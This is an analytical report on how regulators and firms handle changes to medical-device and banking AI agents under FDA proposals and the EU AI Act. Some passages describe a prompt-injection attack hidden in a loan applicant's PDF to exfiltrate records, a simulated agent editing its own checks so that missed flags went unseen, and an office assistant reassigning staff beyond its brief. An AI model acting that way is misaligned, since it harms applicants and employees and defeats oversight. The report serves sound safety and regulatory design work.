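The AI judge that scores the app may also run on another company's model. If that company updates the model, the app's score can change even if the app doesn't. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A maker therefore needs a baseline for the judge as well, including its model version, prompt and scoring rules.

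### When the supplier updates the model

A change that the supplier considers an improvement may not suit the device. For example, the supplier might train the model to be more cautious about drug overdoses. That could be reasonable for a public chatbot, but it might make the diabetes app refuse to help a user who has accidentally taken too much insulin.

The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. The best technical control is *version pinning*, which keeps the product on one version of the model until the product's maker chooses another. The maker can also seek a contract that provides notice of updates, rights to audit the supplier, and help with incidents. The maker could then test a new version alongside the old one, run it in shadow deployment, and switch only if it passes.

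A maker that isn't reliably told when the underlying model changes has to check for changes itself. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers repeat a performance test every night. Patients might still use the altered app for most of a day before the test ran, and a fixed set of questions could miss the change. Nightly tests are therefore useful alongside pinning, which keeps the app on a fixed version of the model, but they are a weak substitute for it.

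Pinning a model version has limits too, because the supplier may eventually retire that version, and keeping it may mean going without a security fix. The maker then needs a second model that it has already tested, or a safe way to suspend the feature. A small company may also struggle to negotiate special terms with a large AI developer, but Covington notes that the FDA still expects the maker to evaluate the finished device.

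### A confidential file from the model's developer

A device maker may lack information that only the model's developer has. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary *foundation model device master file*, which the developer would submit to the agency in confidence. It could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, safety guardrails, and commitments to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application.

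A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this with drug regulation, where a gel capsule manufacturer may not want to share its recipe with the company that fills the capsule, but the FDA needs to know what is inside. One file could serve many device makers and spare the developer answering the same questions repeatedly. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

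This solves the regulator's problem better than the maker's. FDA reviewers could read about a known weakness in dose calculations while the company behind the diabetes app did not know about it and designed no test for it. The file would also be out of date after the next model update unless the developer revised it. The commitment to give notice may therefore be more useful to makers than the technical details, if the developer shares it with them.

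The FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful, and acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are probably a small part of a general-purpose developer's business, and the file would bring no authorisation it could advertise. The developer would also have to give trade secrets to a government agency, and promising notice of updates would slow them down. Innolitics thinks openness could help a developer stand out from its competitors. This might work if enough device makers refused to buy from suppliers without a file.

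The FDA had already suggested the existing master file programme to Innolitics in 2024, for a model used inside another company's device. The new proposal describes what such a file might contain but does not solve the incentive problem.

### Agents that use tools

The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents. It recognises that some, such as those that coordinate care, write clinical documents or contact patients, may not be medical devices. An agent is more likely to be a medical device if it controls another device or takes a clinically significant action, as the diabetes app would if it set the pump's dose.

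For agents that qualify, benchmarking would include testing whether they plan within safe limits, detect when a tool returns an error, and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. The FDA asks whether anything more is needed because agents act autonomously, use external tools and leave fewer chances for human review.

Tools that a hospital adds later may not be subject to review. For example, a scheduling agent that reassigns nurses when a patient monitor sounds an alarm might count as administrative software, and its connection to the monitor could then go unreviewed.

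### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

No test before sale can cover every conversation or future update, so the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for more monitoring (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Makers could repeat the benchmarking periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. AI agents might do some of this supervision, but someone would have to evaluate them too.

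Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it earns any revenue. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with testing and applications, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its argument is strongest for the products discussed here, because their models may change soon after the study ends.

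However, patients bear the extra uncertainty, and monitoring often finds a problem only after it has affected someone. Relying on monitoring makes most sense where errors are easy to notice, cause little harm and can be reversed quickly. A tool that explains insulin might qualify, but an app that sets an insulin pump's dose probably should not, because a single large error could be fatal and checking a sample of conversations might miss it.

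The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Outside such pilots, Lenz has found the agency reluctant to make this exchange, although earlier guidance allowed data collected after sale to resolve some remaining questions about effectiveness.

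It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. The FDA asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies should divide the work. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening". Academic medical centres do a lot of their own checking, but smaller hospitals may be unable to do as much. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed universal monitoring duties in comments on an earlier FDA request, and MedTech Dive reports that the group preferred to rely on existing quality rules.

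The 2026 paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The dispute over legal powers had begun by January 2025, when *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) described AdvaMed as satisfied with the FDA's existing tools, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

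Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for testing devices before sale fit its existing processes, but its ideas for controlling them after sale may need new authority. Current quality rules require a maker to verify a released device again when the maker changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without a distinct design change. If the FDA can't yet require the monitoring it has in mind, relaxing pre-sale testing first would be unwise.

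## Writing a change plan for an AI agent

A change plan approved in advance leaves less for monitoring to catch. The FDA's change plans suit a device whose maker can list a few updates. An agent has many more parts that could change, and some changes are dangerous only in combination. Its plan must therefore define a set of permitted configurations and a test for admitting new ones.

### The configuration list

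Suppose a bank builds an agent to prepare loan applications. It reads applicants' documents, looks up their credit records, writes to them and recommends a decision. Six items describe its configuration.

| Item | What the bank records | A change the plan might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated release | A new release, after the bank repeats every test |
| Prompt | A numbered text file | A correction that passes the regression tests |
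| Tools | Which of ten named tools are on | Switching a tool on or off |
| Permissions | Read only, act after approval, or act alone | A move between levels |
| Data sources | Two credit bureaus and a company register | A new edition of the same register |
| Inference budget | One of four token limits per application | A move between the four limits |

A configuration is then a list *c* = (*m*, *p*, *T*, *r*, *D*, *b*), with one entry for each row. The plan names a set *A* of approved configurations, and the bank may switch freely among them. Before using a configuration outside *A*, the bank must run an admission test. The plan also specifies this test, including the cases, the pass marks and the record to keep. A configuration needs a new review if it fails the test or if the test can't assess it.

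The entries have to be exact. An entry that says only "email" is too vague if the tool can write to anyone, but an outsider can check a limit such as "email to the applicant's verified address". A full plan would also list filters and the number of agents, because changing either can change the risk even if the six items stay the same.

### Choosing which configurations to test

With the model, prompt and data sources fixed, ten tools that can each be on or off make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. Three permission levels and four budgets bring the total to 1,024 × 3 × 4 = 12,288 configurations. If testing one configuration takes 200 simulated applications at $1 each, the bank has these options.

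| What the bank tests | Configurations | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12,288 | About $2.5 million | Rare faults |
| Each pair of tools by itself, at every permission level and budget | 540 | $108,000 | Risks that need three or more tools |
| A compact design that includes every pair of settings | 12 | $2,400 | Many risks that need three or more settings |
| Only the most powerful configuration | 1 | $200 | Risks that appear when something is removed |

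Even the most expensive option gives limited assurance. A test of 200 applications has an 82% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000. The bank would also have to spend the $2.5 million again for every new model release.

Ten tools form 45 pairs, and testing each pair at the 12 combinations of permission and budget takes 540 tests. The compact design needs far fewer because each test has several tools on at once. Twelve tests are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, and no design can use fewer because the permission levels and budgets alone make 12 combinations. But if one test fails, the bank has to run more to find out which pair caused the failure.

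Testing tools in pairs is not always enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a "rule of 2" that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026, based on an idea from the software developer Simon Willison. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect people. The loan agent's document reader brings in untrusted text, its credit-record tool holds sensitive data, and an unrestricted email tool would let it act. An applicant could hide an instruction in a PDF to email out other people's records. The attack needs all three tools, so testing each pair would not reveal it.

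The bank doesn't need to test for this attack if the plan forbids the combination. With those three tools on, the other seven can be set in 2⁷ = 128 ways. With four budgets at the "act alone" level, the plan therefore excludes 512 configurations and leaves 11,776.

Testing the most powerful configuration alone is enough only if removing or restricting a component never raises risk. In that case, if the agent passes with all ten tools, permission to act alone and the largest budget, the bank could argue that the other 12,287 configurations are safe too. Formally, the risk must satisfy *R*(*c*) ≤ *R*(*c′*) whenever *c* has no tool, permission or budget beyond those of *c′*.

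That assumption fails if one of the components is a safeguard. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* simulates 23,000 cases in a lending system. In 3,582 of them, a source needed for the compliance check had not responded, so the system should have passed the case to a person. With a layer that checked and corrected its work, the system decided 6.5% of those cases anyway. Without that layer, it decided 55.1% of them and also missed more of the applicants it should have flagged. The simulation assumed that the layer would detect 85% of errors and correct 92% of those it detected, so it illustrates the direction of the effect better than its size.

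Other restrictions can raise risk. With a smaller token budget, the agent may run out before its final check. If the bank switches off the company register, the agent might take ownership details from a web search instead.

The bank can keep part of the shortcut by making safeguards compulsory. If one of the ten tools is an affordability checker that must stay on, 6,144 configurations remain, and testing the most powerful one gives better evidence about the rest. The bank should still test the smallest budget. It also has to look for tools that both add and reduce risk, such as a web search, which can expose a forged payslip but also bring in a malicious instruction.

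### An agent that edited its own checks

So far, a person at the bank has chosen each setting. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* also simulates an agent that proposes changes to its own harness, and measures how well an admission test, or gate, controls those changes.

The agent screened alerts about the owners of companies. There were five types of alert, based on official designations, bad press or political office. Under the original rule, the agent flagged a case if the alert type counted and the person's stake was at least 25%. Partway through each run, a simulated supervisor reinterpreted the rule in one of three ways:

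- The threshold rose to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Some alert types no longer counted.
- The threshold applied to the *effective* stake, which is the product of the stakes along a chain of companies. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the applicant has an effective stake of 24%, so the agent should now clear the case.

Each reinterpretation made the old harness flag too many cases. To repair it, the agent could add or remove one alert type, or move the threshold in steps of five percentage points. If three rounds of edits failed, it could replace the whole check with the other one in a two-check library. It could not change the model's weights. If thresholds run from 5% to 100%, these edits can produce 2⁵ × 2 × 20 = 1,280 versions of the harness.

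An edit went live only if it met two conditions on past cases:

(errors fixed − errors introduced)/*n* − 1.96 × standard error > 0

share of previously correct cases that become wrong ≤ 0.5%

Here *n* is the number of cases in which the kind of error being fixed could occur. The first condition requires a statistically significant improvement, with the standard error calculated by the same formula as in the patient-monitor comparison. The second protects cases the agent already handled correctly. The gate logged every decision before any edit took effect, and linked the records so that nobody could delete or reorder them unnoticed.

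One rejected edit shows why both conditions matter. The agent proposed to stop treating an official designation as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 cases that the agent should have cleared, the edit fixed 287 false alarms and introduced 4, a clear improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it would also have made 864 of 6,696 previously correct answers (12.9%) wrong, mostly by clearing people the agent should have flagged.

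An agent that learns from visible mistakes will tend to favor such edits. In the simulation, analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and few of the misses. For comparison, the experiment replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any edit that reduced the visible errors in the latest batch of cases. Each version ran 90 times, ten for each of nine combinations of reinterpretation and severity.

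| | With the gate | With the simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted edits that increased errors on cases kept aside | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of required flags missed | 0 | 49 |
| Most edits admitted in one run | 4 | 13 |

A manager who watched only false alarms would have missed the harm and thought that both repairs had worked. In the middle-severity runs where some alert types stopped counting, both versions ended with false alarms on about 2% of the cases they should have cleared. But with the simpler check, the agent missed an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, compared with 1.8% with the gate.

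The gate depends on up-to-date answers for its past cases. When the experiment kept the old rule's answers, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly the correct repair. Someone therefore has to write the supervisor's new interpretation as an executable rule and use it to relabel the past cases before the agent can look for a suitable edit by itself.

The gate also blocked some good changes. In the runs with the most severe change to effective stakes, the correct repair altered so many answers that random errors alone could push it over the 0.5% limit. The agent recovered in only five of ten runs. When the limit was raised to 1%, it recovered in all ten, and the gate admitted no harmful edits. A regulator who approves such a limit must weigh the risk of admitting a bad edit against the harm of leaving a faulty check in place.

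These results show that the gate can sort good edits from bad ones under favourable conditions. All the data were synthetic, and neither the agent nor the program that proposed edits was a language model. The agent applied a fixed rule with a 2% random error rate, and the program searched a list that contained the correct repair. Only one check changed at a time, but changes in a real lending system might interact.

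The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases kept aside came from the same history as the gate's own test cases and got their answers from the same rule. An edit that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other. Even if the 144 admissions had been independent, finding no harmful ones would be compatible with a true rate of harmful admissions of up to about 2%. The low rate of missed flags in a later batch of cases, after the rule had changed, is better evidence.

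### Whether these edits count as predetermined

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* argues that an agent like this one can qualify for the EU AI Act's exemption for predetermined changes if, before the first assessment, the provider documents the permitted edits, the library and the gate.

This is persuasive for the simulated agent, because an assessor could run all 1,280 versions of the harness through the test cases and see in advance every form the agent might take. If a language model rewrote its own instructions, the provider could no longer list the possible results, because a prompt can contain any text. The provider could specify only the test in advance. The paper predicts that a language model would propose edits outside the present list, and identifies this as the next experiment.

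The labels raise a harder problem, because after the supervisor's reinterpretation the gate checks edits against a rule that nobody had written at the time of the first assessment. The provider determined how the agent would look for a repair, but not what would count as a correct answer. If the compliance department encodes the new rule wrongly, the agent will adapt to the mistake. A plan could treat the new rule as a separate change that a second person must approve and the provider must report. The rule is short, so reviewing it would take little work, and the agent could still find the edit by itself.

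The gate protects only against problems that it measures. The simulated cases did not include protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, so a provider would need to add a condition for each group, as with the recruitment system's retraining.

The gate also cannot control a supplier's model updates. For these, the paper recommends pinning versions, recording the tools' responses and regularly running fixed test prompts. The paper describes its legal mapping as a design argument and reports that no examiner has reviewed it.

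### Behaviour that drifts while the agent runs

Even if the bank changes nothing on its list, the loan agent could behave differently in June than in January because it has stored six months of notes about applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* raises the question of when such a change should count as a substantial modification.

It considers some run-time behaviour normal if the assessment covered it, such as choosing among documented tools, learning within a session and looking up documents. If an agent updates its weights from customer data without having been assessed for this, the change may count as a substantial modification. The hardest case is unplanned drift, where memory carried between sessions gradually changes what the agent does, or the agent combines permitted tools to do something outside its documented use. The old tests may show nothing unusual, as with the patient monitor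 that turned out to predict instability.

The paper argues that without a defined boundary around the agent's run-time state, substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design", because the provider can't tell drift from ordinary variation. The Blue Guide's test for altered products doesn't help much, because it depends on a distinct update after which someone supplies the product again. An agent in continuous use may drift without either of these happening.

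The bank should save dated copies of the loan agent's tool list, its memory and the rules that govern its actions, and compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline. Suppose the agent asked applicants for extra documents in 2% of cases when the bank assessed it. In a batch of 1,000 applications, chance would rarely push that figure above about 3.3%, which is three standard errors higher. If it reaches 9%, something has changed, and the bank can restore the memory saved in January and run the same applications again. If the rate falls back to 2%, the memory was probably the cause. If it stays at 9%, the bank should look at the applicants or the supplier's model.

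In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* concluded that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't meet the Act's requirements, and it called this the current legal position. Those requirements don't yet apply to credit scoring, so the conclusion is better read as a warning about what providers will have to show once they do. The reasoning is sound, because a provider can't demonstrate compliance for behaviour it can't reconstruct. The credit-agent experiment doesn't resolve this problem, because the simulated agent had no memory and could drift only through logged edits.

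The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues helps to decide what to save, because one of its six dimensions is how long a change lasts.

| Change | How long it lasts | How a plan can handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Production system prompt, document collection or retrieval pipeline | Until someone replaces it | Number each version and test it before use |
| User's prompt, examples in a request or extra inference compute | One request | Set limits and test at those limits |
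| Temporary adjustment of the model's weights or internal signals | One session | Check that the model returns to its original state |
| Continuous training on new data | Indefinitely, with further changes building on it | Monitor for drift, because nobody can specify the result in advance |

The same instruction can belong in different rows depending on who enters it. If the bank puts it in the system prompt, it persists and needs a version number, but if an applicant types it, it affects only one conversation. Afdideh and colleagues recommend documenting changes to the model's parameters separately from changes to the system.

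Inference compute needs more care than the table suggests. The tokens used on one application have no lasting effect, but the token limit is a stored setting that affects every application, so it belongs on the configuration list. Filters persist too. An agent's memory is the hardest item to manage because it can change with every case. Saving a dated copy each night would let the bank reconstruct the agent's state, but the bank can't test every copy before the agent uses it. It could instead limit what the agent may remember, or clear the memory after each application.

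### What US bank regulators ask for

US banks have long had guidance on testing and changing the statistical models they use, including for credit decisions. Three federal agencies replaced the 2011 version on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose controls for these systems under their own risk management.

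Several of the guidance's principles would suit an agent anyway. A bank should do further analysis before it uses a model for something new, and should consider how models interact as well as the risk of each one. But the guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

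In October, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* described the United States as having no supervisory template for changes to agents. The OCC (2026) partly filled that gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and, following a recent executive order, calls AI "super intelligence". It suggests basing controls on the consequences of a failure, the agent's freedom to act and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

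According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record an agent's purpose, data, connected systems and permitted actions before deployment. After a "material change", it may record them again and reassess the risk. These records cover much of the configuration list, but the framework creates no enforceable requirements, so a bank would not break a rule merely by failing to keep them.

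A bank could define "material change" precisely in its own plan. Giving the loan agent permission to act alone would be material even if the model and tools stayed the same. Removing the affordability checker would also be material, even though it leaves the agent with fewer tools. Switching between two tested token limits would not be material.

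## Responsibility when another firm makes the change

A change plan binds only the firm that wrote it. The bank can promise to retest its loan agent before it switches on a new tool, but not on behalf of the company that supplies the model or a broker that licenses the finished agent and connects it to something else. For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 25 of the AI Act determines which firm is responsible after such a change. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so it does not bind firms yet.

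### Three ways to become the provider

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties, including the conformity assessment, the technical documentation and monitoring after sale. Another firm, such as a distributor or a customer, becomes the provider in any of these cases:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
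2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A firm can change an AI system's purpose without making any technical change. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Other customers may use the same assistant to draft emails, but this company has become the provider of a recruitment system and must assess it.

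A different authority may also become responsible for supervision. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the EU's AI Office supervises most systems built by the same company as their underlying model. If a company builds a system on another company's model, a national authority generally supervises it.

### The first provider's duty to help

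When another firm becomes the provider, the first one stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" but must still cooperate. The original Act described this duty only in general terms. The July amendments specify that, where relevant, the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. They also make a breach punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

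The first provider has no duty to help the firm that changes its system if it clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. This exemption only makes sense for systems that were not already high-risk. A recruitment system, for example, is already high-risk, so its vendor can't use the exemption to avoid helping a retailer that adds video analysis.

The release is reasonable because a supplier that never wanted its product used in hiring shouldn't have to support that use. But the new provider must still complete a conformity assessment without the documents it needs. It ought to choose another supplier, but if it has already built its product, it may be tempted to decide that the product's use isn't high-risk. Schnurr wants official guidance on where a ban on high-risk use must appear, and on whether the supplier must add technical safeguards to support it.

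### Suppliers of models, tools and services

Even if nobody has modified anything, Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each third party that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Firms that release a tool or component as free and open-source software are exempt, unless what they release is a general-purpose AI model.

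This provision does not exempt suppliers that forbid high-risk use. A firm that sells an assistant and clearly bans such use might therefore have no duty to help as the first provider, but still have one as a component supplier. Schnurr (2026) proposes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the supplier's duty should arise only under a direct contract that concerns the high-risk system. A ban in the terms of use would be evidence that no such contract exists, but it would not protect a supplier that had a contract and either marketed its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepted the use.

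Long supply chains complicate these agreements. Suppose a hiring tool runs on one firm's assistant, which runs on another firm's model. The hiring tool's maker may have no contract with the model's developer and may not know who it is. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system, here the hiring tool's maker, so on a literal reading that firm would have to find every supplier and sign an agreement with each. Schnurr would instead have information passed along existing contracts, from the developer to the assistant's maker and then to the hiring tool's maker. This is more practical, but the Act specifies little about the developer's duties to the assistant's maker, and details could be lost between firms.

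An agent may also use services whose operators don't know it exists. When a job-screening agent consults a search engine, for example, the connection lasts only for that query. Search engines are rarely open-source, so the exemption usually doesn't cover them, even if they are free to use. Schnurr treats their status as an open question. *Recital 88*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to components that the provider incorporates into its system, which might exclude a website that an agent happens to visit.

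### An approved update in a hospital

Schnurr's hospital example shows how these duties can fail to catch a change. One vendor's approved update made its risk ratings more accurate for elderly patients, but a second vendor's ward monitor uses those ratings to set looser alarm thresholds for patients rated low-risk.

Suppose the update correctly moves 500 elderly patients a year from high to low risk, and 30 of them later deteriorate on the ward. If the monitor gives early warning in 90% of such cases at the tight threshold and 70% at the loose one, early warnings fall from 27 to 21. Staff would also hear fewer false alarms, so the change might be worthwhile overall. But nobody has compared the two effects, and six fewer early warnings a year would be hard to notice in one hospital's records.

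No one has all the information needed to foresee the problem. The first vendor knows how the ratings shifted, the monitor's vendor knows the assumptions behind its thresholds, and the hospital knows that the two systems are connected.

The update doesn't make any firm a new provider, because neither product has clearly undergone a substantial modification. The first vendor might count as a component supplier to the monitor's vendor, because the monitor uses the first product's ratings. But the hospital's information system connects the two products, and their vendors may have no contract with each other. Under Schnurr's proposal to limit the supplier's duty to direct contracts, they would then owe each other nothing, which seems to be a drawback of the proposal.

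The hospital has contracts with both vendors, so it could close the gap itself by requiring the first vendor to report any shift in the ratings and then asking the monitor's vendor whether its thresholds are still suitable.

### An office assistant that takes on high-risk work

In Schnurr's second example, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. The HR staff still rank job applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. It is unclear whether this use changes the assistant's intended purpose.

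The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a listed use, but not if they profile people. Comparing candidates might count as profiling. On a strict reading, many employers would become providers of high-risk recruitment systems because of what a few employees typed. Schnurr thinks such a low threshold could conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

The assistant's provider then adds planning and the use of external tools, and the company connects the assistant to its email, calendars and personnel files. Suppose a manager asks it to get a late project back on schedule. The assistant reads the performance reviews, decides which employees are slow and gives their tasks to others. Allocating work according to people's behaviour or traits is a listed high-risk use, but the manager only wanted the project back on schedule, and both the provider and the company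 thought of the assistant as an office tool.

The provider made the assistant more autonomous, and the company gave it access to the files. The company could find out what happened from the assistant's logs, if it kept and read them, but the provider may see little of how the company uses the assistant.

It is unclear who, if anyone, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25 requires someone to have changed the assistant's intended purpose, a test Schnurr considers poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. A regulator could argue that a company chooses the purpose once it knows what the assistant does with personnel files and leaves the connection in place. But that argument would favour companies that never look at their logs. It would be safer for the company to keep the assistant out of those files until someone has assessed what it might do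 with them.

### The draft guidelines on linked agents

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, address systems made of several parts. The guidelines are not binding, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on July 23.

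According to Freshfields, the draft treats several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose, or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A firm can't avoid high-risk status by splitting a system into parts. The same applies to agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

Suppose an employer uses four agents to fill a vacancy. The first extracts facts from CVs, the second scores them, the third compares the scores and the fourth sends invitations. The employer might describe some of these tasks as clerical, but under the draft it would have to consider the agents together as one recruitment system. Considering them together would also help the employer find faults in the handovers, such as the third agent reading a missing score as zero.

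The draft helps less with the hospital, because it is mainly meant to determine whether a combination of systems is high-risk, and the hospital case is about who should be responsible for the combination. The draft probably doesn't cover the office assistant. Arthur Cox explains that a system can't be high-risk under the Act's list of uses unless its *intended* purpose is on that list. Nobody intended the assistant to judge employees, so its linked actions would not meet this condition.

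### Who learns of a change

Even if another firm has clearly become the provider, the original provider may not find out. Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act to tell the original provider about a modification. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but the original provider would have to search it and recognise its own product in another firm's entry.

The original provider is most likely to learn of the change when the new provider asks for documents. But if the original provider has banned high-risk use, the new provider has no right to those documents and good reason not to draw attention to itself. A ban may therefore make the original provider less likely to learn that someone has ignored it.

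The original provider may know of a fault that is harmless in office work but dangerous in the new use. For example, an assistant might occasionally confuse two people with the same surname, which is a nuisance in meeting notes but could deny someone a job if the assistant is built into a hiring tool. A provider that doesn't know about the hiring tool can't warn its maker.

Monitoring customers would only partly solve the problem. Schnurr thinks a provider that serves many customers through a programming interface may be unable to monitor every use. Even a provider with few customers may see little of how they integrate its system.

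A developer that publishes its model's weights has less information still. Anyone can run the model on their own hardware, attach tools and remove its safeguards. The developer sees no requests and has no account to suspend. Article 25(4) fits this case badly, because its open-source exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The developer would apparently need a written agreement with every high-risk provider that uses its model, including those that downloaded it anonymously. In practice it can do little more than publish thorough documentation and keep a list of known faults for each version. Published weights do have one advantage for a firm that uses them, since the developer can't change the firm's copy without the firm's consent.

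### Choosing a technique to avoid a legal duty

Firms may also plan their changes to avoid the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law, defeats its aim and saves money. In one of the paper's historical examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead, and obtained similar crops that the rules did not cover.

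An AI firm could stay under the EU's one-third compute threshold by changing a model's behaviour with prompts instead of fine-tuning, because only training counts towards it. The incentive to do this is probably weak at present, since few firms do enough fine-tuning to come near the threshold and prompts are usually cheaper and quicker. For high-risk systems, the choice of technique should make no difference, because Article 25 covers changes to the whole system and its purpose.

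The incentive could grow if regulators lowered the threshold a great deal. A firm that wanted to train a model to refuse dangerous requests might then use a prompt telling it to refuse instead, which users may find easier to get around.

Yew and colleagues also describe "human veneers", where a firm adds a person who nominally reviews the output, then argues that its product isn't autonomous enough to be an AI system under the Act. People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the review may not make the product any safer. The Commission's draft guidelines give little support to a related argument, that human review takes a system out of the high-risk category. Freshfields notes that human involvement is required for systems already classified as high-risk, although it may help show that a system has only a limited or preparatory role.

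Firms could save a lot of money by avoiding the rules. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. But they acknowledge that there is little documented avoidance of the Act so far, so their case rests mostly on how firms have responded to other laws.

### Supplemental type certificates in aviation

For decades, aviation regulators have dealt with changes made by other firms. A manufacturer obtains a type certificate for an aircraft design. If another firm wants to make a major change to that design, such as adding a cargo door, it must obtain a *supplemental type certificate* by showing the regulator that the changed aircraft still meets the applicable safety standards. Under US rules, a change is major if it has an appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything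 else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly.

In aviation, the firm that holds the supplemental certificate is responsible for its change. It must provide maintenance instructions and report certain failures, while the original manufacturer remains responsible for its own design. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the new provider becomes responsible for the whole system, including a model it may be unable to inspect. The aviation arrangement seems better because each firm is responsible for the part it understands.

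Aviation's system for approving modifications works partly because aircraft are easy to trace. Each has a serial number and maintenance records, so an inspector can find out what anyone has changed. Engineers can start from the certified design and calculate how a new door affects the strength of the fuselage. An authorised person must approve the work before the aircraft flies again, and the regulator can ground an aircraft that it considers unsafe. Major changes are also slow and expensive enough that regulators can review them.

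A general-purpose assistant has no certified design to compare with the changed version. Nobody keeps a public record of the tools customers attach to it, no licensed engineer approves a new connection, and a customer can make ten changes in an afternoon. There is no established way to calculate how a new tool will affect a model's behaviour.

High-risk systems come closer to meeting these conditions because they will have an assessed baseline and technical documentation. A supplemental certificate might therefore work for a company that sells an add-on for a hospital's patient monitor, but it would be far less practical for an add-on to an AI office assistant.

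Changes can also interact badly in aviation. Supplemental certificates commonly leave the installer to determine whether a change is compatible with earlier ones. In 1998, Swissair Flight 111 crashed after a fire, killing all 229 people on board. Another firm had installed the plane's entertainment system under a supplemental certificate. Canadian investigators found that the switch crews used to cut power to the cabin did not turn the system off. They also found damage from an electrical arc on one of the system's cables, but could not establish that this had started the fire. As in the hospital example, the review had not properly addressed how the new system would work with the rest of the plane.

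### Who should have which duties

**Duties on the integrator.** The firm that connects the components is usually the only one that knows how they fit together, so it should have the main duty. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider's basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. With this list, the hospital would know that an update to the risk ratings also concerns the ward monitor. It still wouldn't know how the ratings had changed, and a small firm can't thoroughly test a large model, so integrators need information from their suppliers.

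**Contract terms.** A contract can require that information with little burden, for example through advance notice of updates, a list of known faults and a named contact. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for suppliers of high-risk systems. Schnurr would limit requests to what the provider needs to meet a specific legal duty, but allow broader requests about components that affect the system's risk more. Without such limits, suppliers with many customers could receive large numbers of speculative questions.

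Some information is too sensitive to give to a customer. The supplier could instead give it to an authority, as the FDA's proposed foundation model master files would allow, but Article 25(4) provides no clear basis for this. Contracts also don't bind firms that never signed them.

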